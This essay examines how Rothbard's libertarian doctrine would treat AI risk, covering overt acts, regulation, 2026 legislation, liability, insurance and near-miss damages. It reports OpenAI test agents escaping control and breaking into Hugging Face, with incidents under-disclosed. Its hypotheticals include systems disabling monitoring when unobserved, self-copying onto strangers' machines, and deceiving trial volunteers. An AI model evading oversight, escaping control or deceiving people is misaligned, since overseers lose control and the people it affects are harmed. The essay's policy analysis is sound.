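According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but it had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. In Rothbard's system, an incident would lead to a lawsuit only if the agents had invaded someone's property and the owner found out. No attorney general would investigate on the owner's behalf.

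Hugging Face could bring its own case or sell its claim to someone else. It could also forgive OpenAI, as Rothbard's pacifist forgives his attacker, and then nobody could sue over the break-in. Much of California's case concerns the danger that OpenAI's conduct could pose to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Under Rothbard's rules, people who have only been in danger cannot sue.

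## What the doctrine permits AI developers to do

Rothbard died in 1995, so his position on modern AI has to be inferred from rules he wrote for guns, smoke and radiation. The main rule for a developer who has not yet harmed anyone is that nobody may use force against him until he commits an overt act. Whether the rule permits force early enough to prevent a disaster therefore depends on when such an act first occurs in the development or use of a dangerous AI system.

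### From buying chips to attacking people

Suppose a company wants to build a system more capable than any human. It starts by buying tens of thousands of specialised chips and installing them in a data centre. Under Rothbard's rules, this is trade between willing parties, and owning the chips wrongs nobody, just as owning a gun wrongs nobody. Seizing the chips at this stage would be a very effective way to stop the project, because they are expensive, hard to hide and essential to it, but it would be theft. If the company's generators filled the neighbours' gardens with smoke, the neighbours could ask a court for an injunction, but the court could not act against the data centre because of what the company was building inside it.

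Next, the company trains the system. Its chips adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well on the tasks its developers have set. Even if the developers privately believe that the finished system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, training it crosses no one's boundary, because they are only doing arithmetic on their own machines. Cutting their power cables to stop them would invade their property.

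The company may then use the system internally to write software and help design its successor. This can shorten the time outsiders have to intervene. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. An overt act can also occur at this stage, as when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, which had the right to repel them. But if a system stays on its owner's machines, Rothbard's rules protect it however capable it becomes.

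The company releases the system to willing customers. If one of them uses it to make a poison, Rothbard's treatment of the speaker and the rioters suggests that only the customer is a criminal, unless the company planned the crime with him. If the company publishes the model for anyone to copy, force soon becomes almost useless, because thousands of people may have their own copies.

The first clear overt act may come only when the system acts against people, for example by stealing money or breaking into the controls of a power station. Rothbard would let people fight back immediately. They would have many chances to stop a system that steals for six months before it does anything worse, but almost none to stop one that behaves well until it can kill everyone in a day.

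Even a slow attack might be hard to stop under Rothbard's rules. Suppose the system has copied itself onto 100,000 strangers' computers. Defenders may block an attack from any of them, but a dormant copy is not attacking anyone, and the computer's owner has done nothing wrong. In *The Right to Self-Defense*, a Mises Daily excerpt from *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard held that the right of self-defence ends where it begins to infringe on someone else's property. Defenders would therefore need each owner's permission to wipe the machine, and a single refusal could let the system survive.

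People could also lose control permanently without any overt act. Companies that replaced their workers with AI might win every contract, then buy land, factories and power stations from willing sellers, and leave more and more decisions to their AI systems. People who lost their livelihoods this way would have no more claim than Rothbard's razor blade seller. Anyone who foresaw the outcome could refuse to sell their own land but could not stop their neighbours from selling.

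### Dangers that are "vague and future"

On a strict reading of Rothbard, AI developers are entitled to run even an enormous risk. He warned in *The Right to Self-Defense* that if people may use force against threats that are "vague and future", they can excuse any tyranny. An AI catastrophe seems to fit this description, since nobody can say which system would cause it, or when. Other libertarians' views support the same conclusion. George H. Smith distinguishes accidents from threats, and Block allows nuclear power stations, so training a powerful AI system is not aggression if it is like running a reactor.

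The strict reading depends on two premises, that a danger must be close in time before anyone may resist it and that the size of a possible disaster does not let people defend themselves sooner. Rothbard seems to have accepted both, although his word "imminent" leaves some doubt about the first. The reading does not also require that people may never resist an accidental danger. Rothbard would have let the bystander Brown shoot Smith to stop a stray bullet, although Smith meant Brown no harm.

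Much of the worry about AI is as vague as the fears behind Prohibition, but a future danger can be specific. Suppose testers find that a particular system tries to disable its monitoring whenever it seems to be unobserved, and its owner plans to connect it to the internet on Friday. The testers can identify the system, the person responsible and the likely mechanism of harm, so the only remaining reason to wait would be that the system has not yet been connected.

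People have made the same complaint about Rothbard's views on war. A Mises Daily article on foreign policy considers the objection that if a country acts only against direct threats, "it may be too late". It replies that Rothbard did not ignore threats but disagreed with advocates of war about what counts as one. That reply is reasonable for war, because a country that strikes early is certain to kill people to prevent something that may never happen. Stopping a training run need not kill anyone. On Rothbard's view it would still violate the developer's property rights, but a mistake would do much less harm.

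### Dynamite beside the house

A libertarian who wants to let people act sooner might start with a man who stacks dynamite on his own land, beside his neighbour's house. He attaches a fuse, builds a barrier that would direct the blast towards the house, and insists that the whole thing is only a decoration. Most people would say that the neighbour need not wait for him to strike a match before acting.

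Unlike someone who has set a timer, this man must still decide to light the fuse. So the argument must assume that preparation can be an overt act if it is close enough to completion and has no believable innocent purpose. Rothbard might have accepted this. Barnett's formula excludes preparation that is remote from the time and place of the crime, but the dynamite is next to the house and the man could light it in seconds. Rothbard might also have called the man's preparation an assault, like pointing a gun.

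Stopping dangerous research is harder to justify. Suppose the man is instead building a home-made reactor, or breeding drug-resistant bacteria to study them. He wishes his neighbour no harm, but is far more confident in his own skill than anyone else is. The neighbour may intervene only if a high probability of serious injury is enough to justify it, whatever the man intends. Barnett's correction had already dropped the requirement of intent, but it still required an overt act to be more than "risky". Somebody must also judge the probability. Rothbard disliked the natural test, which is what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence.

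Applying the argument to AI also requires a factual premise about how dangerous AI is. Nearly everyone agrees that dynamite is dangerous, but well-informed people disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The analogy could therefore justify force against a particular system that had behaved alarmingly in tests, but gives much weaker support for stopping AI research in general.

Developers would also have a reason to be open. Neighbours have less reason to fear a reactor builder who publishes his safety plans and admits respected inspectors, and they may reasonably suspect that his reactor is unsafe if he refuses. Private inspectors could do some of a regulator's work without a statute. But Rothbard's own rules weaken this incentive. He held that people have a right to keep silent and wanted to abolish subpoenas, so a court could not order a developer to hand over its test results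 or make its engineers testify.

Block's argument against keeping a nuclear bomb, a weapon that nobody can aim, in a city might also apply to an AI system whose owner could not control whom it harmed. But most AI developers are building general-purpose tools, which Block would presumably put with the reactors and virus laboratories he allows. To use his argument against them, someone would have to show that it rests on the bomb's danger rather than on its being a weapon. Rothbard would also have needed to be persuaded that merely possessing something could be a crime.

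### The building-code argument

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard used the example of a collapsed building to argue against safety regulation. If A puts up a building and sells it to B, and it promptly collapses, A should compensate B and perhaps face punishment, once B has proved his case in court. But a legislature that imposes building codes and inspections also burdens builders whose buildings have not collapsed. They have committed no tort or crime, and the rules may have little to do with safety. Rothbard concluded that every such statute and administrative rule is itself a criminal interference with property.

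He added that courts often excuse a builder whose building collapses if it had passed inspection. Similarly, a developer whose AI system hurt someone might cite a passed government test as a defence. This is a real danger, especially if the tests are easy to pass, and it is a reason not to treat approval as a defence. A legislature could still require inspections while holding builders strictly liable for collapses.

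The argument from innocence is more fundamental. Suppose 1,000 builders each put up a block of flats, and ten of the blocks will collapse. Inspecting every block, at $5,000 each, would find all ten. Rothbard objects that the other 990 builders would pay for inspections they did not need, but nobody knows beforehand which builders those are. He also seems to treat the builders of the ten faulty blocks as innocent until their buildings fall, even if one of them knows that his pillars are cracking.

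B at least chose to buy the building and could have paid an engineer to inspect it first, but a passer-by under the wall made no such choice, and neither would most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill. Builders learn from collapses, and after the first few, insurers raise their prices and buyers become more careful. Liability can improve building this way because each collapse leaves most people alive and most buildings standing.

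### The proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed something much like a building code for AI. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models, the most capable ones, should be tested and audited as aeroplanes are, and that the government should block or reverse a release that falls short. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under these principles, the government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

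Rothbard's rules would condemn compulsory oversight of AI developers. An evaluator who entered an office without the owner's consent would be a trespasser, and an official who stopped a training run would be an aggressor against people who had not invaded anyone's person or property. But Rothbard could not have objected to the embedded evaluators Anthropic has invited in, because he would judge an inspection by whether the company had agreed to it, however useful it was.

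Amodei thinks the danger of building AI depends on how carefully companies train, test and restrain their models, and he rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. If he is right, careful developers have a better case for being left alone than careless ones. Negligence law could treat the two groups differently, at least after an accident, but under Rothbard's strict liability both may go ahead until they invade someone, and both owe full damages if they do.

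A draft Senate bill raises the same difficulty. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care is the negligence standard, which Rothbard thought too vague to enforce even after an injury.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders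 superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is close to Rothbard's argument. The bill's ban on possession also contradicts his view that owning a weapon is no crime. Under his rule of proportionate punishment, a developer who had deprived nobody of anything could not deserve any time in prison.

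Reason's other objections do not depend on Rothbard. It pointed out that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", the process by which AI designs better AI, and that its sponsors say today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. The ban would therefore cover systems already in use. A better draft could fix these problems and still not satisfy Rothbard. Reason also complained that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Rothbard's view gives this objection little support, since he wanted people held liable even for invasions they had taken every care to avoid.

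People don't have to be libertarians to oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but says the bill goes too far. Amodei opposes a pause altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both weigh the danger of AI against the drawbacks of restricting it. Rothbard would object even if the restriction had almost no drawbacks and the danger were very great.

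Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook for legislation to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

### What people may do instead

Rothbard's doctrine leaves people many ways to pressure an AI developer without using force. *The Right to Self-Defense* describes people who organise a boycott of a factory with pickets, leaflets and speeches. They may cost the owner a lot of money, and their reasons may be trivial or even immoral, but he commits a crime if he uses violence to stop them. The same rule would protect people who tried to ruin an AI company because they thought it reckless. Its engineers could resign, banks could refuse to lend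 to it, and power companies could stop supplying it once their contracts allowed.

Refusing to sell chips would probably be the most effective of these, because a developer cannot easily do without them. A chip maker could also rent out its chips and reserve the right to take them back if a customer trains a system above an agreed size. Rothbard would let the maker enforce this condition because it would still own the chips. But a rival could offer the same customer chips without conditions.

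Amodei describes a similar pressure, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The pressure works best on practices that recruits or customers can see and care about, because a company has less to gain from a costly precaution that outsiders don't notice.

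Developers may also agree to slow down together. Rothbard rejected all statutes, including the antitrust laws that might stop them. But he held that a mere promise is not enforceable. If A merely promises to give B a sum of money in six months and then refuses, A may have behaved badly, but he has stolen nothing, so B cannot use force to make him pay. A company's promise to delay training would be no more binding. When Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, he gave nobody, on this view, a right to enforce the delay.

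A bond might solve this problem, although Rothbard did not discuss such a case. Suppose five developers each give $1 billion to a trustee, and any developer that starts training before an agreed date forfeits its money to the other four. The trustee would already hold the money, so it would not have to force anyone to pay. The arrangement covers only companies that join it. If a sixth developer refuses to join and keeps training, the others may denounce it and refuse to trade with it, but they may not use force to stop it.

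Insurance has the same limit, because Rothbard allowed it only if it was voluntary. An insurer could require tests, inspections and good security before covering a developer, and charge more for a dangerous system. But the developers who most needed oversight would have the strongest reason not to buy insurance, and forcing developers to buy it before they had harmed anyone would be a form of regulation.

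### Freedom and the survival of the species

Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, gives a reason to doubt that voluntary measures could be enough. Huemer is a philosopher who has himself defended anarchism, and he was looking for the best argument against libertarianism. He estimated that if the human species lasts another million years with 8 billion people at a time, each living for 80 years, the number of future lives will be

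8 billion × 1,000,000 / 80 = 100 trillion

A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the species early therefore has an expected loss of 100 million lives. Rothbard would have rejected this calculation, because he denied that anyone can add up losses across people, let alone people who do not exist yet. But the rest of Huemer's argument does not depend on the calculation.

Huemer argued that technology tends to become more powerful and cheaper, and that people can turn almost any useful technology to harmful ends. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything at little cost. Most people would never want to, but somebody would. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in a given year, and that any attempt would succeed. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 8 billion people tries is

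1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000 ≈ 99.97%

Huemer considered three remedies. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, but they might not recognise them all in time. People could build defences, but he thought destroying things was usually easier than protecting them. Finally, everyone, including government officials, could live under constant surveillance so that others could intervene as soon as anyone started doing something dangerous. He disliked the last idea and asked his readers for a better one.

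One reader suggested making manufacturers and distributors liable for what people do with dangerous products, so that they would investigate their customers. Rothbard could not have adopted this proposal, because it would make a developer who sold a dangerous model to a stranger liable for the stranger's crimes. It might appeal to a libertarian who accepts strict liability.

Another reader gave the answer a Rothbardian would probably give. He wrote that the state has historically been the best means for a small group to destroy whole peoples, and that nobody should assume a government would handle these dangers better than a market. Rothbard's essay on nuclear weapons supports the first point, since states had built enough of them to kill most of mankind. A government with the power to inspect every data centre could also use what it learned to build dangerous systems of its own.

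Huemer replied that governments do create such risks, but that individuals with the same technology would together create far greater ones. Suppose only ten governments could destroy the world, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. Each government would be a million times as dangerous as one of the individuals, but the total risk would be only about 1% a year. That is much better than near-certain extinction, but if nothing changed for a century, the chance of disaster would still reach about 63%.

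His argument does not yet apply fully to AI, because only large companies can build the most capable systems. Governments can watch a few companies without watching everybody, so his first remedy may be enough for now. It will be less adequate if powerful systems become cheap to build or if developers publish them. Restricting a few companies early might therefore make a government less likely to want to monitor everyone later. Rothbard feared that each restriction would lead to more, but frightened people could also accept a tyranny after a catastrophe or a narrow escape from one.

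The danger of state power also cannot explain why Rothbard would protect a reckless developer. If a private defence agency in his stateless society shut down a training run before any overt act, he would call it an aggressor too, even though it could not tax anyone, pass laws or build an empire.

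## Disasters that leave nobody to sue

Rothbard's legal system has no regulators, so it relies on lawsuits to deal with dangerous conduct. Only the victim, his heirs or someone who has acquired the claim may sue. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, he added that a criminal should be free to buy off the victim, and that once the victim takes the money, nobody else may prosecute.

This system can fail after a disaster for four reasons. The disaster may kill everyone who could sue, or do more damage than the people responsible can pay for. Its victims may not have been born yet, or the harm may spread so widely that nobody can trace who injured whom. Any legal system that acts only after an injury has these problems. Other systems can partly make up for them with public prosecutors, compulsory insurance and safety rules, but Rothbard's principles exclude all three.

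### Dead and unborn victims

If an AI system kills everyone, no legal system can respond, because no prosecutors or heirs will be left. Rothbard's rule makes a difference in smaller disasters. Suppose an AI-designed virus kills all 500 people on a remote island, along with everyone who would have inherited from them. A state could still prosecute whoever released the virus, but nobody could bring a case under Rothbard's rule.

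Each islander could have prepared for this by signing over the claim for his own death to a defence agency on the mainland, which would then have had a financial reason to pursue the culprit. Rothbard did not discuss such a contract, but his rules seem to permit it. The arrangement works only if the agency survives the disaster.

Unborn people cannot sue under any system, but a legislature can pass laws to protect them. Rothbard's rules protect them only once they are alive. Suppose a man buries a drum of poison, and sixty years later it leaks and injures a ten-year-old girl. She has a claim because the poison has invaded her body, even though she did not exist when he buried it. But he may well be dead by then, and Rothbard held nobody else responsible for what he did.

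A permanent loss of human control might leave someone born afterward with no claim. If AI systems had stolen her parents' land before she was born, she could claim it as their heir, but not if her parents had sold it. Rothbard held that people born too late to find unowned land properly bear that risk themselves.

Extinction would also prevent an enormous number of people from being born. On Rothbard's theory, rights begin with a person's ownership of his body, so people who never exist have no rights to violate. Somebody who accepts this can still think the loss of those future lives is the worst thing about extinction.

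Rothbard's demand for strict causality and his rejection of class actions make it especially hard to sue over widely spread harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who wants to use lawsuits to make AI safer, thinks this is less of a problem for AI than for climate change. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that a victim of climate change would have to sue practically the whole world, whereas AI harm is likely to come from a specific system that somebody deployed. His argument seems right for a system that escapes from a laboratory, but less so for a gradual loss of control to which thousands of companies contribute.

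### A firm with $50 billion

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion is about to run an AI system that has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. That is what a million deaths come to at $10 million each. The expected harm is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

but victims cannot collect more than the firm has, so it can expect to pay at most

0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

If the firm expects to earn $1 billion from the system, it will profit from running it, even though other people's expected losses are a hundred times that amount. If the disaster kills everyone, the firm pays nothing.

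The firm also has too little reason to be careful. A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion but save the firm only $250 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not spend $300 million on it. Such a firm also would not care whether the disaster did $10 trillion of damage or $20 trillion. Weil wrote in Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to worry about doing even more harm.

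The firm's owners would also die in an extinction, so they have a reason to avoid one. But Weil pointed out that their loss is far smaller than the world's, so a gamble can look good to them even if it is terrible for everyone else.

Rothbard would have rejected the $100 billion figure because it adds together different people's losses. But the firm's side of the calculation depends only on how much money the firm could lose, which is at most $50 billion however many people it kills.

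Under Rothbard's rules, victims might not even be able to collect the $50 billion. He denied that a corporation can act, so victims would have to sue the individuals who committed the act, and a few engineers and managers are unlikely to own that much. Rothbard did suggest that courts might add imprisonment, or forced labour to repay the victim, to the remedies for torts. The threat of prison could deter people who have little money to lose, but not from risking extinction, because no court would be left to imprison them.

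### What insurers can cover

Insurance lets a firm cover more damage than it could pay for on its own. Weil said in 2024 that policies usually covered at most about $10 billion, and Filan calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths. In the example, such a policy would raise the amount available to victims from $50 billion to $60 billion, still less than 1% of the damage.

Anthropic itself has warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. The warning appeared in the documents for its stock market listing, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers have been pulling back from AI, and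 proposes four government measures to build up the insurance market.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that the leading AI companies would own together. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each company would lose money when another had an accident, so they would have a reason to watch one another. A Rothbardian could welcome this, since Rothbard approved of people pooling their risks as long as nobody had to join. But the companies could not pay for a disaster that cost more than their combined worth.

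Other proposals require state action. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. Trout (2024) would make developers pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, based on its estimated danger.

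State legislatures have received proposals both to extend developers' liability and to limit it. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developers have access to the evidence about design and training. Rothbard also wanted strict liability, though not by statute. The bill would also allow courts to hold companies along the supply chain jointly liable, but Rothbard accepted joint liability only for people who had acted together.

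OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over AI disasters. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill covers events such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage. It would protect developers who had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list the bill among state laws enacted by early August. Rothbard would have opposed this bill as well, because under strict liability a developer is liable for the harm it causes even if it took care.

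### Charging more for near misses

If nobody can sue after the worst disasters, a court could charge developers extra for smaller accidents that might have become disasters. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, comes to have very different values, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thought that for each such catastrophe there would probably be many near misses, as when a system tries to take control from its owners and fails. He would make owners strictly liable for near misses and require insurance when the damages might exceed their wealth. They would owe

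D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with M above zero and F above one. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. One condition is that the owners monitored the system negligently. The others are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property.

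Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3. If an AI agent steals $2 million and four of the conditions apply, its owner owes $12 million × 81, or $972 million. If all eight apply, the owner owes about $79 billion for the same theft.

Hanson wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger is large and cost little if it is small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, well known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, said he could see it helping if enforced worldwide. Weil objected that the formula gives all eight conditions equal weight and that several of them are matters of degree. A reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *Foom Liability* (2023), guessed that liability would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive, but still thought it worth trying. Its author worried most about laboratories that are overconfident about safety. Even if such a laboratory dismisses the risk of extinction,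 it may respond to the cost of insuring against a medium-sized accident.

Weil would also charge for near misses, but he would base the charge on an estimate of the larger risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagined an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue, but the episode also shows that the developer had released a system that might have done something much worse. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. A patient's share would be

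S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to collect damages. CP is the patient's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss for which people can collect. EP measures how much precautions against the patient's injury would also reduce the risk of such disasters. If halving the danger to the patient would also halve that risk, EP is 1. If it would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all injuries that courts can compensate.

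Suppose the developer had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that loss has an expected cost of $80 billion. If 20 patients have equal losses, and precautions against each injury would reduce the extinction risk equally, each patient receives $4 billion in punitive damages.

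The firm worth $50 billion could not pay this either. Weil therefore combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave in February, he plans to require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. The scheme would still fail for a larger risk, since a 1% chance of extinction, priced in the same way, comes to $800 trillion.

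US law would also have to change, because courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to compensation. The scheme also depends on near misses. Weil conceded in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability is hard to use against uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. He also accepted, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent large ones. EP is meant to account for this, but a jury would have to estimate EP.

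Rothbard would have let the patients sue over what the AI system did to them. But the $80 billion is a penalty for endangering billions of other people, whom the system never touched and who are not parties to the case. Without that penalty, the developer could settle cheaply with the patients, and under the victim-only rule nobody else could sue him.

### Paying everyone in advance

*Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023) proposed charging developers before any accident happens. Its author, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, began with ordinary insurance. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of doing ten times more damage than they can pay for, they can pool their money and cover the unlucky ones. Soares called taking such a risk without cover "theft with extra steps", because the person who takes it keeps the profit if all goes well and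 leaves other people with the loss if it doesn't.

An ordinary insurance policy against extinction would be worthless because nobody would be alive to make a claim, so an insurer could sell it for almost nothing. Soares therefore wanted developers to pay everyone on Earth now in exchange for being allowed to endanger them. He compared this to charging airlines a very small sum for the chance that a plane will crash on somebody's house. A payment made in advance is not really insurance, as one commenter on his post pointed out, and is closer to buying people's consent.

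Soares would set the price by multiplying the chance of destroying the world by the value of everything humanity might achieve. This again raises the problem of future people. He left open whether they have a stake in the deal and how anyone could collect payment for them. No company could pay such a price in cash, so he suggested letting developers borrow against what their technology would earn if it succeeded. A commenter objected that a company planning to keep 10% of the universe could promise to keep only 9% and go on endangering everyone as before.

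Another commenter complained that nobody could agree on the probability, since people's degrees of belief differ and there are no past extinctions to count. The commenter would currently accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but said that someone with $50 million might refuse any sum. Since developers would have to satisfy everyone, a single refusal could block the deal. Even if all but one person in a million agreed, about 8,000 people would refuse.

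### The price of a 0.38% risk

One commenter tried to work out what developers would owe. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, had put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. The commenter valued the world at 20 times its yearly output and spread the payments over the 77 years to 2100. World output was then about $100 trillion a year, so the calculation is

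20 × $100 trillion = $2,000 trillion

0.0038 × $2,000 trillion = $7.6 trillion

$7.6 trillion / 77 ≈ $99 billion a year

or about $100 billion. This is roughly $12 a year for each person on Earth, which many people would probably think too little for a risk to their lives.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The commenter noted that valuing the world by its output leaves out the value of human life. At $10 million a life, the bill would be about $4 trillion a year. With the original valuation but a 10% chance of disaster, it would be about $2.6 trillion. The calculation also includes no interest on later payments and no credit to developers for the good that AI might do. The 0.38% is the risk from all AI over the rest of the century, so somebody would have to divide the bill among companies, including some that do not exist yet.

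The commenter was also uneasy about applying the method to very small risks. Anyone whose actions had even a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year.

### Whether a Rothbardian could accept the charge

Soares wrote that libertarians could tell AI developers to stop until they had paid, without compromising their ideals "even one iota". Whether he is right depends on what happens to a developer who refuses to pay. Soares would prefer that civilised people refuse to trade with that developer, and Rothbard would allow such a boycott. But Soares doubted that the world could organise one. As a last resort, he supported a worldwide shutdown enforced by states, which Rothbard's principles forbid.

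He also suggested that whoever catches thieves could deal with people who take risks they cannot cover. That means using force, and he and Rothbard cannot both be right about that. If endangering people does not violate their rights, as Rothbard held, the developer owes them nothing and anyone who makes him pay is robbing him. If it does, then by Rothbard's reply to Nozick, paying them does not make endangering them permissible unless they agree. Either way, a Rothbardian could not accept a price that an insurer or a court imposed on people who had not agreed to it.

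Other libertarians might accept such a charge. Nozick's principle of compensation, like Soares's charge, lets payment settle some conflicts over risk without everyone's agreement, although the payment goes to the person restrained and not to the people endangered. These libertarians would still have to trust whoever estimated the risk. A commenter sympathetic to libertarianism objected that Soares would punish people for harm that others merely expected them to do, and that lawmakers could abuse this power against activities that a free society should allow. This objection is serious for AI, because estimates of its risk differ widely.

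Another commenter compared the proposal with Rothbard's writings and concluded that strict libertarians probably could not count the risk of an AI catastrophe as a violation of rights. The commenter saw this as a reason to doubt strict libertarianism, because endangering all of humanity seems so obviously wrong.

Rothbard wrote that no group may decide that "another group should be forced into assuming their risks". He was thinking of people who make others guarantee their incomes. Soares could say that a developer who might do $10 trillion of damage but can pay for only $50 billion of it is also making others bear his risks. A Rothbardian would reply that the developer has not forced anyone, because he has not yet committed an overt act. But the usual reason for letting people take risks under strict liability is that they will have to pay for any harm they do, and this developer would leave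 more than 99% of the $10 trillion unpaid.
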